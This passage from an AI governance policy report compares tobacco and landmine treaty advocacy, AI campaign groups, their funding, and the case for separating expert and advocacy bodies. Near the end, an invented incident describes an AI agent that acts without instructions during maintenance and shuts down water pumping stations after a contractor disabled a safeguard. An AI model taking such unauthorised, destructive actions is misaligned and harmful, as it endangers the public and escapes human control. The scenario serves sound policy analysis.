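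Both studies could be right, since the treaty may have done more to stop young people from starting than to cut the total number of cigarettes smoked. Their disagreement over whether it worked better in rich or poor countries is harder to explain. Neither study had a good comparison group, because almost every country ratified the treaty. The evidence for the policies themselves is stronger. Many national studies have found that taxes, smoke-free laws and advertising bans reduce smoking where governments enforce them.

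None of this research measures the effect of advocacy. The evidence for that effect is testimony, such as Jacob's and the interviews in 12 countries, and cases like Uruguay's, where campaigners plainly changed the outcome. A better test would compare countries whose local groups received ratification grants with similar countries whose groups did not.

### The case for harm reduction

Some critics argue that the alliance and WHO have the wrong target. Smoke causes most of the harm from tobacco, so these critics want governments to help smokers switch to smoke-free products such as vapes and nicotine pouches. GSTHR notes that the convention's own definition of tobacco control includes harm reduction. It cites New Zealand, where smoking fell from 28.9% in 2000 to 10.9% in 2021, and the United Kingdom, where it fell from 24% in 2005 to 10.8% in 2025. Both governments endorse vaping as a way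 to quit smoking.

GSTHR also objects to how the conference works. Nearly all of it takes place behind closed doors, and only 28 non-governmental organisations have observer status, compared with 3,782 at the UN climate talks. None of the 28 represents people who use the newer products. GSTHR also argues that poorer countries' dependence on Bloomberg's money gives a single donor too much say over their laws.

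The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control replies that harm reduction should mean carrying out the measures already in the convention, and that companies use the term to sell addictive products and escape regulation. It opposed creating any new body to study the question. The *WHO tobacco trends report* from PAHO, WHO's partner body in the Americas, quotes Etienne Krug of WHO as saying that e-cigarettes are "hooking kids on nicotine earlier".

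GSTHR receives a grant from Global Action to End Smoking, formerly the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which had a funding agreement with the tobacco company Philip Morris International until 2023. Tobacco Tactics' *New STOP briefing looks at Global Action to End Smoking’s 2024 tax* reports that STOP, an industry watchdog, found that Global Action still funds projects with Philip Morris money. GSTHR discloses the grant and says the funder had no part in its paper.

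GSTHR's funding is a reason to check its claims, but it doesn't refute them. Its national figures are weak evidence that vaping reduces smoking, because New Zealand's decline began before vapes were widely available and both countries also tax cigarettes heavily. Its complaint about closed meetings is stronger. The alliance refuses to work with the industry or with "agents who work to further its interest", and campaigners who apply that phrase broadly could exclude critics who have a reasonable case and no industry money.

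### Landmines: a treaty without inspectors

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that Human Rights Watch and five other groups founded in 1992, helped bring about the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Parties promise never to use, make or keep antipersonnel mines and to clear those already in their territory. They report their progress each year, but no inspectorate checks their reports. The treaty's small Implementation Support Unit helps parties but does not investigate them.

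The campaign therefore set up the Landmine Monitor to do its own checking. Its researchers compare governments' declarations with news reports, field evidence and other sources, and publish the results every year for each country, including those that never joined the treaty. They have no right to enter military depots, so a government can hide a stockpile from them. Using mines is harder to hide because it leaves craters, fragments and victims. A government that has laid mines must then either explain itself to the other parties or deny published evidence.

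The 2026 edition reports that mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which attributes the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) names the wars in Myanmar and Syria as the main causes. Casualty counts are a poor measure of compliance, because Myanmar is not a party to the treaty and old explosives keep killing people for decades. In the same year, teams cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from MAG, a charity that removes mines.

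The landmine treaty's worst recent losses were lawful withdrawals. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. The treaty lets a party leave six months after giving notice unless it is at war. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) conveys the campaigners' alarm. They had spent decades making mines shameful, but that did not stop democracies from leaving when they feared an invasion by Russia, which, like China and the United States, had never joined.

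### What carries over to AI

Advanced AI resembles tobacco in ways that would both help an advocacy body and give it more to do. A few rich companies dominate the industry and can lobby many governments at once. Small countries lack specialists, so their delegates would welcome briefings and draft laws. Developers could also respond to strict rules by moving to countries with looser ones, as Hoffman's group suspects tobacco companies did. That makes ratification by those countries especially valuable.

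Other features differ enough to change the work.

| | Tobacco | Landmines | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | Settled before the talks | Visible in the victims | Disputed for the gravest risks |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Usually, in shops and statute books | Often, once someone uses a mine | A missing law, yes; a secret training run, rarely |
| Does the treaty need the industry's help? | Little | Little | A great deal |
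| Military value | None | Moderate | Potentially very high |

Shipton thinks the tobacco campaigners could shun the industry partly because most tobacco measures did not depend on its cooperation. Governments negotiating a pandemic treaty, by contrast, needed drug companies to make vaccines, and campaigners never united against those companies in the same way. AI is closer to the pandemic case, since developers hold much of the evidence about their own models and make products that many people value. AI campaigners would also have to agree on their demands, which now range from safety rules to a complete halt.

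Copying Article 5.3 would therefore deny the parties to the Example Treaty information they need. A narrower rule could work better. Companies would give evidence in public sessions, governments would publish their other contacts with them, and no delegation could include a developer's staff. States that own or heavily subsidise AI companies would still represent the industry's interests, as China does with tobacco.

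An AI version of the Landmine Monitor could cover part of the treaty well. Its researchers could record which parties had ratified, which had passed a law requiring review of training runs above 10^26 operations, and whether regulators had published any reviews. They could compare the data centres a government declared with satellite images and electricity records. But a large data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or serving customers, so inspectors would still have to find illegal runs.

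The military row of the table is the most worrying for an AI treaty. Five European governments left a ban on a fairly simple weapon when they felt threatened. A government that believed a rival was secretly training a more powerful model would have a stronger motive to leave. Campaigners could do little to reassure it unless inspectors could show that the rival was complying.

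## Who could staff and pay for an advocacy body on AI?

Groups that already campaign for a treaty on advanced AI could supply an advocacy body's first staff. But most of the specialist groups are small and short of money, and none has yet had an AI treaty to put into practice.

### Whom the campaigners try to persuade

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has written a 356-page memo on how to persuade the dozen people it thinks could sway President Trump. It met 23 officials of leading AI companies on a tour of the United States, and says it now has working channels to four of the dozen people it hopes to persuade. There is little sign that this access has changed policy, since Trump was still warning against regulation in November 2026.

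ControlAI, a non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, lobbies legislators. According to its *2025 Impact report*, it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, and over 110 UK lawmakers now recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. In the United States, ControlAI has held more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and has helped people send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September on bills in both countries that would ban superintelligence. ControlAI's briefings may have contributed to these bills, as may the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

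PauseAI relies more on public protest. It wants a treaty to pause development of the most capable systems until governments can ensure safety and democratic control. Its German branch drew about 90 people to the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November, according to PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), and hundreds marched in London later that month, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. Boero's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (2026) reported that the French branch planned a march from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one. The German branch has had more success with professors than with crowds. It says 153 of them, including the prize-winning mathematician Peter Scholze, signed an appeal for an AI safety agreement, and it says it is in contact with more than 100 offices in the German parliament.

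Two other groups work mainly on treaty proposals. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, promotes the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which its director, Otto Barten, helped write. The International AI Governance Alliance (IAIGA) calls itself a "Plan B" that could produce a vetted treaty very quickly if governments suddenly wanted one. When it announced itself, it was still exploring what to do and recruiting a team.

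Both groups were among 22 organisations behind AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself.) The organisations asked governments to open negotiations on international thresholds and on an authority able to verify them. That same week, more than 27 heads of state and government had signed a call for AI to remain under human control, so campaigners had specific leaders they could press to keep that commitment.

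Broader coalitions joined the advocacy in 2026. In March, unions and religious groups signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside ControlAI and PauseAI. An American walkout to "freeze AI" in October had 18 partner groups, including a nurses' union, according to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. The widest call for a treaty came on 29 September from more than 60 organisations and experts (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

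The September call goes well beyond the Example Treaty. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text, which demands a binding agreement and an immediate halt to the development and sale of frontier AI. The halt would last until governments met five conditions, including criminal liability for executives and strict controls on AI in health and finance. An advocacy body built on this coalition would have many more members than one built on ControlAI or PauseAI, but they would probably spend much of their time debating what to demand.

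### What they live on

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI spends about $7,500 a month, with one full-time director, a part-time operations chief and no office. In autumn 2026 it was seeking $30,000 to cover the next 90 days and $800,000 for the following 18 months. The larger sum would let it spend about six times as much each month.

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 across more than 15 countries in its first three years. In mid-2026, it had enough money to last until October. Miller, who runs its British branch, says the branch costs about £100,000 a year. The international office had been paying for it but could do so only until the end of June 2026, and PauseAI now expects national branches to raise their own money.

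ControlAI achieved its 2025 results with fewer than 15 people. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate that about $50 million a year would give ControlAI a concrete chance of securing an international ban within a few years. Another version of the plan, ControlAI's *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, puts that chance at 10%. One reader objected that the plan assumes powerful people will see AI as a danger to everyone, including themselves, and that this approach has already failed disastrously. If the reader is right, an advocacy body would achieve more by making governments face consequences for inaction than by briefing them.

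Opponents of strict rules have far more money. Leading the Future, an American political fund backed by technology executives and investors, had raised over $100 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). That would fund ControlAI's plan for two years, or the Baruch coalition at its present size for more than a thousand years. A former Trump aide planned to spend another $100 million promoting the administration's pro-AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026).

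### From winning a treaty to carrying one out

Once the Example Treaty was in force, a ministry with no AI specialists would need a draft law more than a further briefing on extinction risk. Someone would also have to check each year which parties had passed such a law. The table lists a hypothetical but plausible staff for a treaty with about 60 parties.

| Post | Number | Main task |
|---|---|---|
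| Lawyers | 5 | Help ministries write laws that require review of large training runs |
| Compliance researchers | 5 | Record each party's laws and the reviews its regulator publishes |
| Technical analysts | 3 | Explain changes to the compute threshold and check governments' claims |
| Regional coordinators | 6 | Support campaign groups in each region |
| Managers and fundraisers | 3 | Run the office |

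If each post cost $120,000 a year, including travel and office space, the 22 staff would cost $2.64 million. Grants of $25,000 to local groups in 40 countries would add $1 million. The total of $3.64 million is about 40 times what the Baruch coalition spends now and 7% of what ControlAI is asking for.

The campaign groups have few people who could fill the legal posts. PauseAI UK generally leaves treaty texts and enforcement details to others, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. PauseAI has listed a policy director with international legal expertise among the hires it would make with more money. Research institutes are a better source of lawyers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the institute grew from 20 to 28 staff in 2025 and received 6,089 applications for its seasonal fellowship, up from 638 the year before. Many people evidently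 want this kind of work, but a young researcher in AI law may know little about how a bill passes through a national parliament such as Indonesia's.

Technical analysts could come from training programmes such as those of GovAI, a research centre. Recent trainees from this small pool have gone to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government. An analyst who hoped to join a developer next might be lenient towards it, so the advocacy body would need waiting periods like those proposed for auditors.

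Volunteers could do much of the basic compliance tracking. PauseAI's German branch has 15 local groups, whose members could check whether parliament had passed the required law and write to legislators if it had not. Volunteers would struggle to judge whether a regulator's review of a training run was thorough or a formality, so the paid researchers and analysts would do that.

### Paid by governments or by donors

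The parties could create an official organ to do these jobs, or leave them to an independent coalition.

| | Official organ | Independent coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets its agenda? | The parties, usually through an agreed work plan | Its members and board, within what donors will fund |
| Can it criticise a powerful party? | Cautiously, because that party helps to decide its budget and leadership | Yes, unless it relies on that government for money or access |
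| How long does its money last? | As long as the treaty if contributions are compulsory, and less if they are voluntary | Until the current grants end, which may be a matter of months |

An official organ would suit the lawyers best, since a ministry is more likely to share a draft bill with staff its own government helped appoint. Compulsory contributions would also let the organ promise several years of help. But on the UN's scale, the largest contributor pays 22%. If the parties copied that scale, their largest contributor could withhold about $800,000 of the hypothetical budget, enough to pay for six posts.

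Some independent coalitions would find it harder than others to criticise a government. The Baruch coalition depends on access to Trump's circle, and Guerreschi offers the president a legacy "worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes" for leading a treaty. A group that had won that access would risk losing it by publishing evidence that the United States was ignoring the treaty. PauseAI has less access to lose, and the route of its Paris protest targeted both leading AI powers.

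Having both an official organ and a coalition makes more sense than choosing one. The official organ could employ the lawyers and some of the analysts, and the coalition could employ the compliance researchers and regional coordinators, so that governments would not be paying the people who publicize their failures.

### Keeping the advocacy body independent

AI companies already fund policy organisations. OpenAI awarded $1 million to 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI, according to *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026). One recipient was the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. The average grant, about $71,000, would fund the Baruch coalition for nine months. A group that small might hesitate to criticise a donor that large, although research grants don't prove that a company controls the recipient.

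Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together, takes money from both corporations and philanthropies, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). That suits its purpose, but a body that presses governments to restrain AI companies could hardly take corporate money. Separate accounts would partly solve this problem. Quartz (2026) reports that RAISE US, a group formed with money from companies and philanthropies to prepare workers for AI, pays for its policy lab with philanthropic money. But the companies would still support the rest of the organisation, so the lab's staff would have some reason not to offend them. A treaty advocacy body would do better to refuse all gifts from AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies.

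Philanthropy has its own problems. The Baruch coalition lists $70,000 in donations, $60,000 of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and has reported a further $45,000 from the same fund. About nine-tenths of this money therefore came from one source. Most of the fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Tallinn has long supported work on AI risk, and nothing suggests these grants were meant to protect an investment. But a ban on company money that did not cover investors' money would leave an obvious gap.

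A limit on each donor's share would reduce this dependence, but it could ruin a small group. If no donor could provide more than 20% of income, a group with $10,000 from other sources could accept only $2,500 from its main supporter. The limit should therefore apply only once yearly income passes, say, $1 million. Until then, the group could publish every large gift. Donors could also pool their money. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* lists 17 funding partners that together supported 60 organisations across 27 countries. Pooling makes it harder for one donor to dictate a grantee's work, though grantees still depend on the fund's decisions.

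Rich countries would dominate an advocacy body that grew out of the specialist groups. ControlAI plans to be present in every G7 country, and PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia in mid-2026. The September call for a moratorium had signatories from more of the world, including Media Rights Agenda in Nigeria. The advocacy body could reserve board seats for each region, as the tobacco alliance did. It could also let those board members decide how to spend the grants for local groups, because seats alone would do less to reduce rich countries' dominance.

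An advocacy body would also have to account for itself to the public. PauseAI rules out paying its board from the funds it raises and promised to publish its first annual report within six months of the end of 2025. The body should add a public register of its meetings with governments, since it would demand the same openness from companies.

### The case against treaty advocacy

Some people in the field think campaigning for a treaty is premature. When the International AI Governance Alliance consulted 30 organisations, it found no consensus on what to do, and a general belief that a treaty would be much more viable after a "warning shot" or a global catastrophe. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Both views are compatible with preparing early, because governments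 in a crisis tend to use whatever text is already drafted. The objection that it is too early is much stronger against opening country offices now, before there are any laws for them to help write.

Others object that a treaty would hold back useful technology. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Leading the Future criticises AI regulations that it says stifle innovation. Guerreschi concedes that many people fear a treaty could become authoritarian or withhold AI's benefits, and calls this fear understandable. How much useful technology a treaty would hold back depends on its terms. A ban on superintelligence would leave today's products on sale, while the moratorium proposed in September would withdraw some of the most capable models that people already use. Reviews above 10^26 operations would delay only a few projects. An advocacy body that refused to discuss these drawbacks would deserve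 less trust from governments.

A third objection is that elected governments should decide how to regulate AI without pressure from unelected groups. This has some force against a plan, financed largely by one fund, to change American policy through a dozen influential people. It is weaker against campaigns that ask voters to write to their representatives, who remain free to refuse. Governments would also still face pressure if the treaty campaigners stopped. Leading the Future, which wants Congress to set a single national framework for AI, had backed candidates in nearly 30 races by June.

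## Should the expert body and the advocacy body be kept apart?

The argument for separation has three steps:

1. The parties to a treaty act on findings that they trust.
2. They trust a finding less if the people who made it are campaigning for an outcome.
3. The two jobs therefore need different staff, money and leadership.

### Do governments act on findings they trust?

In 2003 David Cash and colleagues, who studied how science reaches environmental policy, argued that advice has an effect only if it is credible (scientifically sound), relevant to a decision somebody has to make, and legitimate (the people affected consider the process fair). Improving one quality can damage another, and the UN AI panel faces such a trade-off between credibility and legitimacy. Oweke warns in the Council on Foreign Relations article that isolating experts completely from governments can make their findings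 irrelevant to policymakers.

Trust in the experts cannot overcome a strong national interest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. An impartial scientific panel would not have removed that objection. Trust probably matters most for governments that are undecided or mildly opposed, because a government that already wants a stricter limit will use any report that helps its case.

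The political scientist Roger Pielke described four roles that scientists can take in policy, summarised in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026). A pure scientist does research without regard to policy. A science arbiter answers factual questions, and under the Example Treaty would report whether models trained with 10^25 operations are dangerous. An honest broker sets out the alternatives, and would explain what to expect from a limit of 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26. An issue advocate argues for a particular choice, and would tell the parties to choose 10^25.

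An expert body could be an arbiter or an honest broker. An honest broker's advice is more relevant to the parties' decision than an arbiter's, but its list of options can favour one side. For example, if the current limit is 10^26 and the experts compare it only with lower limits, they have left out the option of raising it.

### Does campaigning cost scientists their credibility?

The best-known experiment on whether advocacy harms a scientist's credibility found that it usually does not. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University recruited more than 1,200 American adults. Each read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Advocacy did not harm his credibility in five of the six cases, PsyPost's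 *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) reports. The exception was a post supporting nuclear power. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, warned colleagues not to mistake it for a "green light", according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

In January 2025, van Sebille's group showed 996 Dutch adults a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version, a fictional professor gave only facts. In the other, he also urged readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers rated him from 1 to 7 on nine traits, such as honesty and expertise. Average scores were between 5.1 and 5.3, and he scored slightly higher when he advocated, mainly because he seemed more sensitive. But his advocacy helped him most with readers who worried about climate change, and tended to hurt him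 with those who did not.

Garden tiles are an easy test, as van Sebille and colleagues acknowledge, and the professor's personal story may explain some of his gain. They also cite a 2021 study in the United States and Germany, by Viktoria Cologna and others, which found that advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy. An expert body on AI needs governments to consider it objective as well as honest.

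Other experiments found larger losses. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose social media posts revealed their party leanings, and confirmed the main results with 2,000 more. Compared with neutral academics, strong Republicans were rated 39% less credible and moderate Republicans 9% less, while strong Democrats were rated 11% less credible and moderate Democrats 7% less. Respondents mostly marked down academics from the opposing party. However, the main experiment measured the effect of belonging to a party, not of supporting a treaty. A 2020 study by Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland, cited in *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, is a closer test. People who read that tackling climate change required new policies or behaviour tended to trust climate scientists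 less.

Institutions can lose trust in the same way. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* describes a 2023 experiment on the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. Learning of the endorsement greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal and made them less likely to request its articles on vaccines. It barely changed Biden supporters' trust.

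These results are fairly consistent. Scientists who advocate lose little trust with audiences that share their goal or have no strong view, and much more with audiences that see them as opponents. A campaigning expert body would therefore lose trust mainly among the governments most reluctant to limit AI. If the Example Treaty had 60 parties and needed a two-thirds vote to change its annex, 21 reluctant governments could block a lower threshold. But none of these experiments tested diplomats, who have advisers and instructions from home and may care more about who gains from a finding than about whether the scientists behind it campaign.

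### How much has to be separate?

Even if campaigning reduces trust, one organisation could keep its experts and campaigners in different departments. Whether that is enough to protect trust depends on which resources the departments share.

Leadership is the riskiest thing for the two bodies to share. A single director would decide whose budget to increase and could delay an inconvenient finding until after a vote. Shared funding would cause similar problems, because donors who gave to win a stricter treaty would be disappointed by a report that found less danger. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls for governments to fund the UN AI panel through pooled or ring-fenced contributions. It also calls for a firewall between the scientists and the panel's secretariat, which is coordinated by a UN office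 with its own policy mandate.

Staff are the hardest to separate, because few people understand both compute thresholds and treaties. Both bodies would need some of them.

### The double mandate of the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has both promoted nuclear technology and checked for its misuse since 1957. The comparison is imperfect because an AI advocacy body would promote a treaty, not a technology. But the leaders of a combined expert and advocacy body would be in a similar position to the IAEA's leaders, whose inspectors could find evidence that reflects badly on what they publicly promote.

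The agency has shown independence, but its work helping governments has sometimes conflicted awkwardly with its work inspecting them. In March 2003, it told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. This contradicted the United States, its largest contributor, days before the invasion. In November 2008, however, the agency's board approved a small project to help Syria plan a nuclear power plant while inspectors were investigating whether Syria had secretly built a reactor. Several Western governments objected.

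The IAEA limits such conflicts by keeping inspectors in their own department and paying for most of their work from compulsory contributions. Another department handles technical help, which is funded mostly by voluntary contributions. Both departments still answer to the same director general and board.

Governments have been stricter about separating promotion from regulation in their own countries. In 1974 the US Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a separate agency. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to keep nuclear regulators effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power.

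One reason to tolerate mixing the two roles internationally is that it attracts members. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and gain access to peaceful technology. Hatz describes a similar plan for AI, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate advanced AI at home and share its benefits widely. A separate organisation could distribute those benefits.

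The IAEA's experience suggests that experts can be independent without having an organisation of their own. Separate staff and funding, and a legal right to inspect, have allowed its inspectors to contradict a superpower. AI experts would be easier to accuse of bias, though, because much of their evidence would require judgement, whereas nuclear inspectors can often weigh and count material.

### The case for a single body

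Some critics doubt that anyone can separate facts from values. Salvaggio argues that the UN AI panel's attempt at a neutral definition of AI was itself political. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues add that the panel's July report emphasised advanced AI and catastrophic risk, much as some of its most prominent members do in their own research. They object that the panel never explained how it ranked its topics, though they do not question those members' integrity.

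Values also affect how much evidence experts require. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that models trained with 10^25 operations could help a novice make a weapon. Whether they should call these models dangerous depends on how much worse a missed danger would be than a false alarm. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make such value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. The experts could reduce the problem by reporting the 70% and letting the parties decide whether it is too high. They would still have made smaller value judgements in estimating that figure, so separating the two bodies reduces the influence of values but doesn't remove it.

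Another objection is that governments ignore neutral reports. Scientific American cites the ozone layer, where scientists who argued for banning the harmful chemicals helped build support for the Montreal Protocol. But the protocol's technology panel does not recommend policy. The ozone case therefore supports letting individual scientists campaign, but it does not show that the assessment body must. Campaigning also does not always produce action. In the Dutch experiment, readers of the advocacy text felt no more called upon to replace their tiles than readers of the neutral one.

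Two bodies would also cost more than one. A merger would save at most $720,000 a year on the hypothetical advocacy office, if it made all of that office's technical analysts, managers and fundraisers unnecessary. That is little compared with the harm a wrong or distrusted finding could do.

A merged body whose staff agreed would also avoid public disagreements, which give reluctant governments an excuse to wait. But disagreement between two separate bodies can expose a mistake that a single body would have an interest in hiding. The World Health Organization provides both expertise and advocacy on tobacco, but the gravest risks of AI are still in dispute, so governments have more reason to distrust AI experts who campaign.

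### Yoshua Bengio's two roles

Separate organisations can still share people. Yoshua Bengio has co-chaired the UN AI panel since March 2026 and also campaigns in his own name. In September he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (BNN Bloomberg, *'We're losing control,' Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). A week later he told the Security Council that companies building the most powerful systems "offer no convincing technical solutions" to the risks (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

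On 8 October he went further in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He urged those who put safety first to quit the leading developers, called for a slowdown and rejected the companies' argument that they must stay ahead of China and one another. Five days later he was among more than 400 scientists who called for an international body to record failures to contain AI systems, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026).

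This could harm the panel's impartiality. The United Nations' *FAQ* promises that the panel will not prescribe policy, but that is harder to believe when a co-chair calls for a slowdown. An official in Washington who reads the panel's next report could reasonably ask whether the co-chair had settled on its conclusions in advance. The letter may also strain relations within the panel, because the co-chair urged safety-minded staff to leave companies including Google DeepMind, where panel member Joelle Barral is an executive.

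Bengio also has an institutional interest. The letter promotes LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, and says it needs "people like you". He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, and Germany also donates to the panel. LawZero has no shareholders, and its success would not necessarily enrich him. But if the panel found that companies' current methods are unsafe, LawZero would have a stronger case for money and staff.

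It can be argued that Bengio's campaigning does no harm, because the panel's rules say that members serve in a personal capacity and he is one of 40 members. His views were well known before the General Assembly appointed him, so governments can take them into account more easily than if he had kept them private. A rule against campaigning might exclude many of the scientists who know most about the dangers. His letter was addressed to employees and contained no request that the panel or any government adopt a particular rule.

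Bengio has also shown that he can distinguish evidence from opinion. At a panel on 21 September, he separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. At the same event, Barral said "investing in fear" was not helpful. She works for a company with an interest in calmer debate, so Bengio is not the only member whose public remarks align with an employer's interests.

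*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines how Bengio's roles interact. Bengio sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research programme that awarded LawZero up to £697,756. The government says the board has no part in choosing grants. But when a member of the House of Lords asked what interests the board's members had declared and whether anyone had stood aside, the published answer did not address this. Kahl makes no allegation against Bengio, but criticises the fact that each institution can follow its own rules without checking how a person's roles affect one another. Kahl considers the UN panel a better example, because officials assessed candidates' interests before nomination and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary.

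None of this shows that Bengio has biased a finding. The more serious problem is that, as co-chair, he helps to run the drafting and speaks for colleagues who may disagree with him. He could leave the chair to someone else and keep campaigning as an ordinary member, speaking only for himself. If he stayed as co-chair, he could at least hand over any text about the companies he has criticised.

### One incident, two designs

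An invented incident shows how separating or combining the two bodies would work in practice. A company in a state that has joined the Example Treaty trains an AI agent with 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the treaty's limit, so nobody reviews it. While doing maintenance for a water company, the agent shuts down pumping stations in three countries, leaving two million people without water for a day.

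| Day | Two bodies | One merged body |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts send a graded alert without advice; campaigners call for a pause on similar agents | One statement contains both the alert and the call for a pause |
| 9 | The developer gives the experts its logs in confidence | The developer sends a summary, fearing that campaigners will use the logs against it |
| 40 | Experts find that the agent acted without instructions, but that a contractor had disabled a safeguard | Staff suspect the same but lack the logs to prove it |
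| 45 | Campaigners revise their demands and seek a sponsor for a limit of 10^25 | The body proposes the limit itself, with a draft law attached |
| Conference | Governments argue about the limit | Governments argue about the limit and whether the body had made up its mind on day 1 |

A merged body does better at the start. A frightened minister who wants to know what happened and what to do gets both answers in one document. A merged body also turns findings into proposals faster. With two bodies, the minister might read only the advocacy body's statement and mistake it for the experts' view.

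Separation helps once the cause is in dispute. The developer has less reason to withhold its logs, and the experts can report the contractor's mistake without retracting a demand of their own. The campaigners may be embarrassed if they blamed the agent alone on day 1, but the experts keep their reputation. If the logs had been public and the cause obvious from the first hour, the merged body would have done better throughout. A law compelling developers to hand over their logs would also remove much of the advantage of separation.

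### Rules for contact

The two bodies would still have to talk to each other. Experts need to hear which questions ministries are asking, and campaigners need to understand the findings they quote. The following rules would let them do so without merging:

- The parties fund the expert body through fixed contributions, and neither body gives money to the other.
- Nobody works for both bodies at once, and anyone who moves between them waits a year. A conflict-of-interest committee reviews all of an expert's outside roles together.
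- Ordinary members of the expert body may campaign in their own names, but they stand aside from drafting on that subject. Chairs do not campaign while they hold the post.
- Campaigners submit evidence through a public channel that companies can also use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed one advisory council for industry and another for civil society, which would give each side a formal way to reach the experts.
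- Both bodies publish a record of their meetings with each other within two weeks.
- Campaigners receive a finding when everyone else does, with no advance draft. The experts then answer factual questions from any side and publish the answers.
- If campaigners, companies or governments misquote a finding, the experts publish a correction within five working days.
- In an emergency, the experts' alert contains only facts and its severity grade. Campaigners may respond immediately, but not under the expert body's name or logo.
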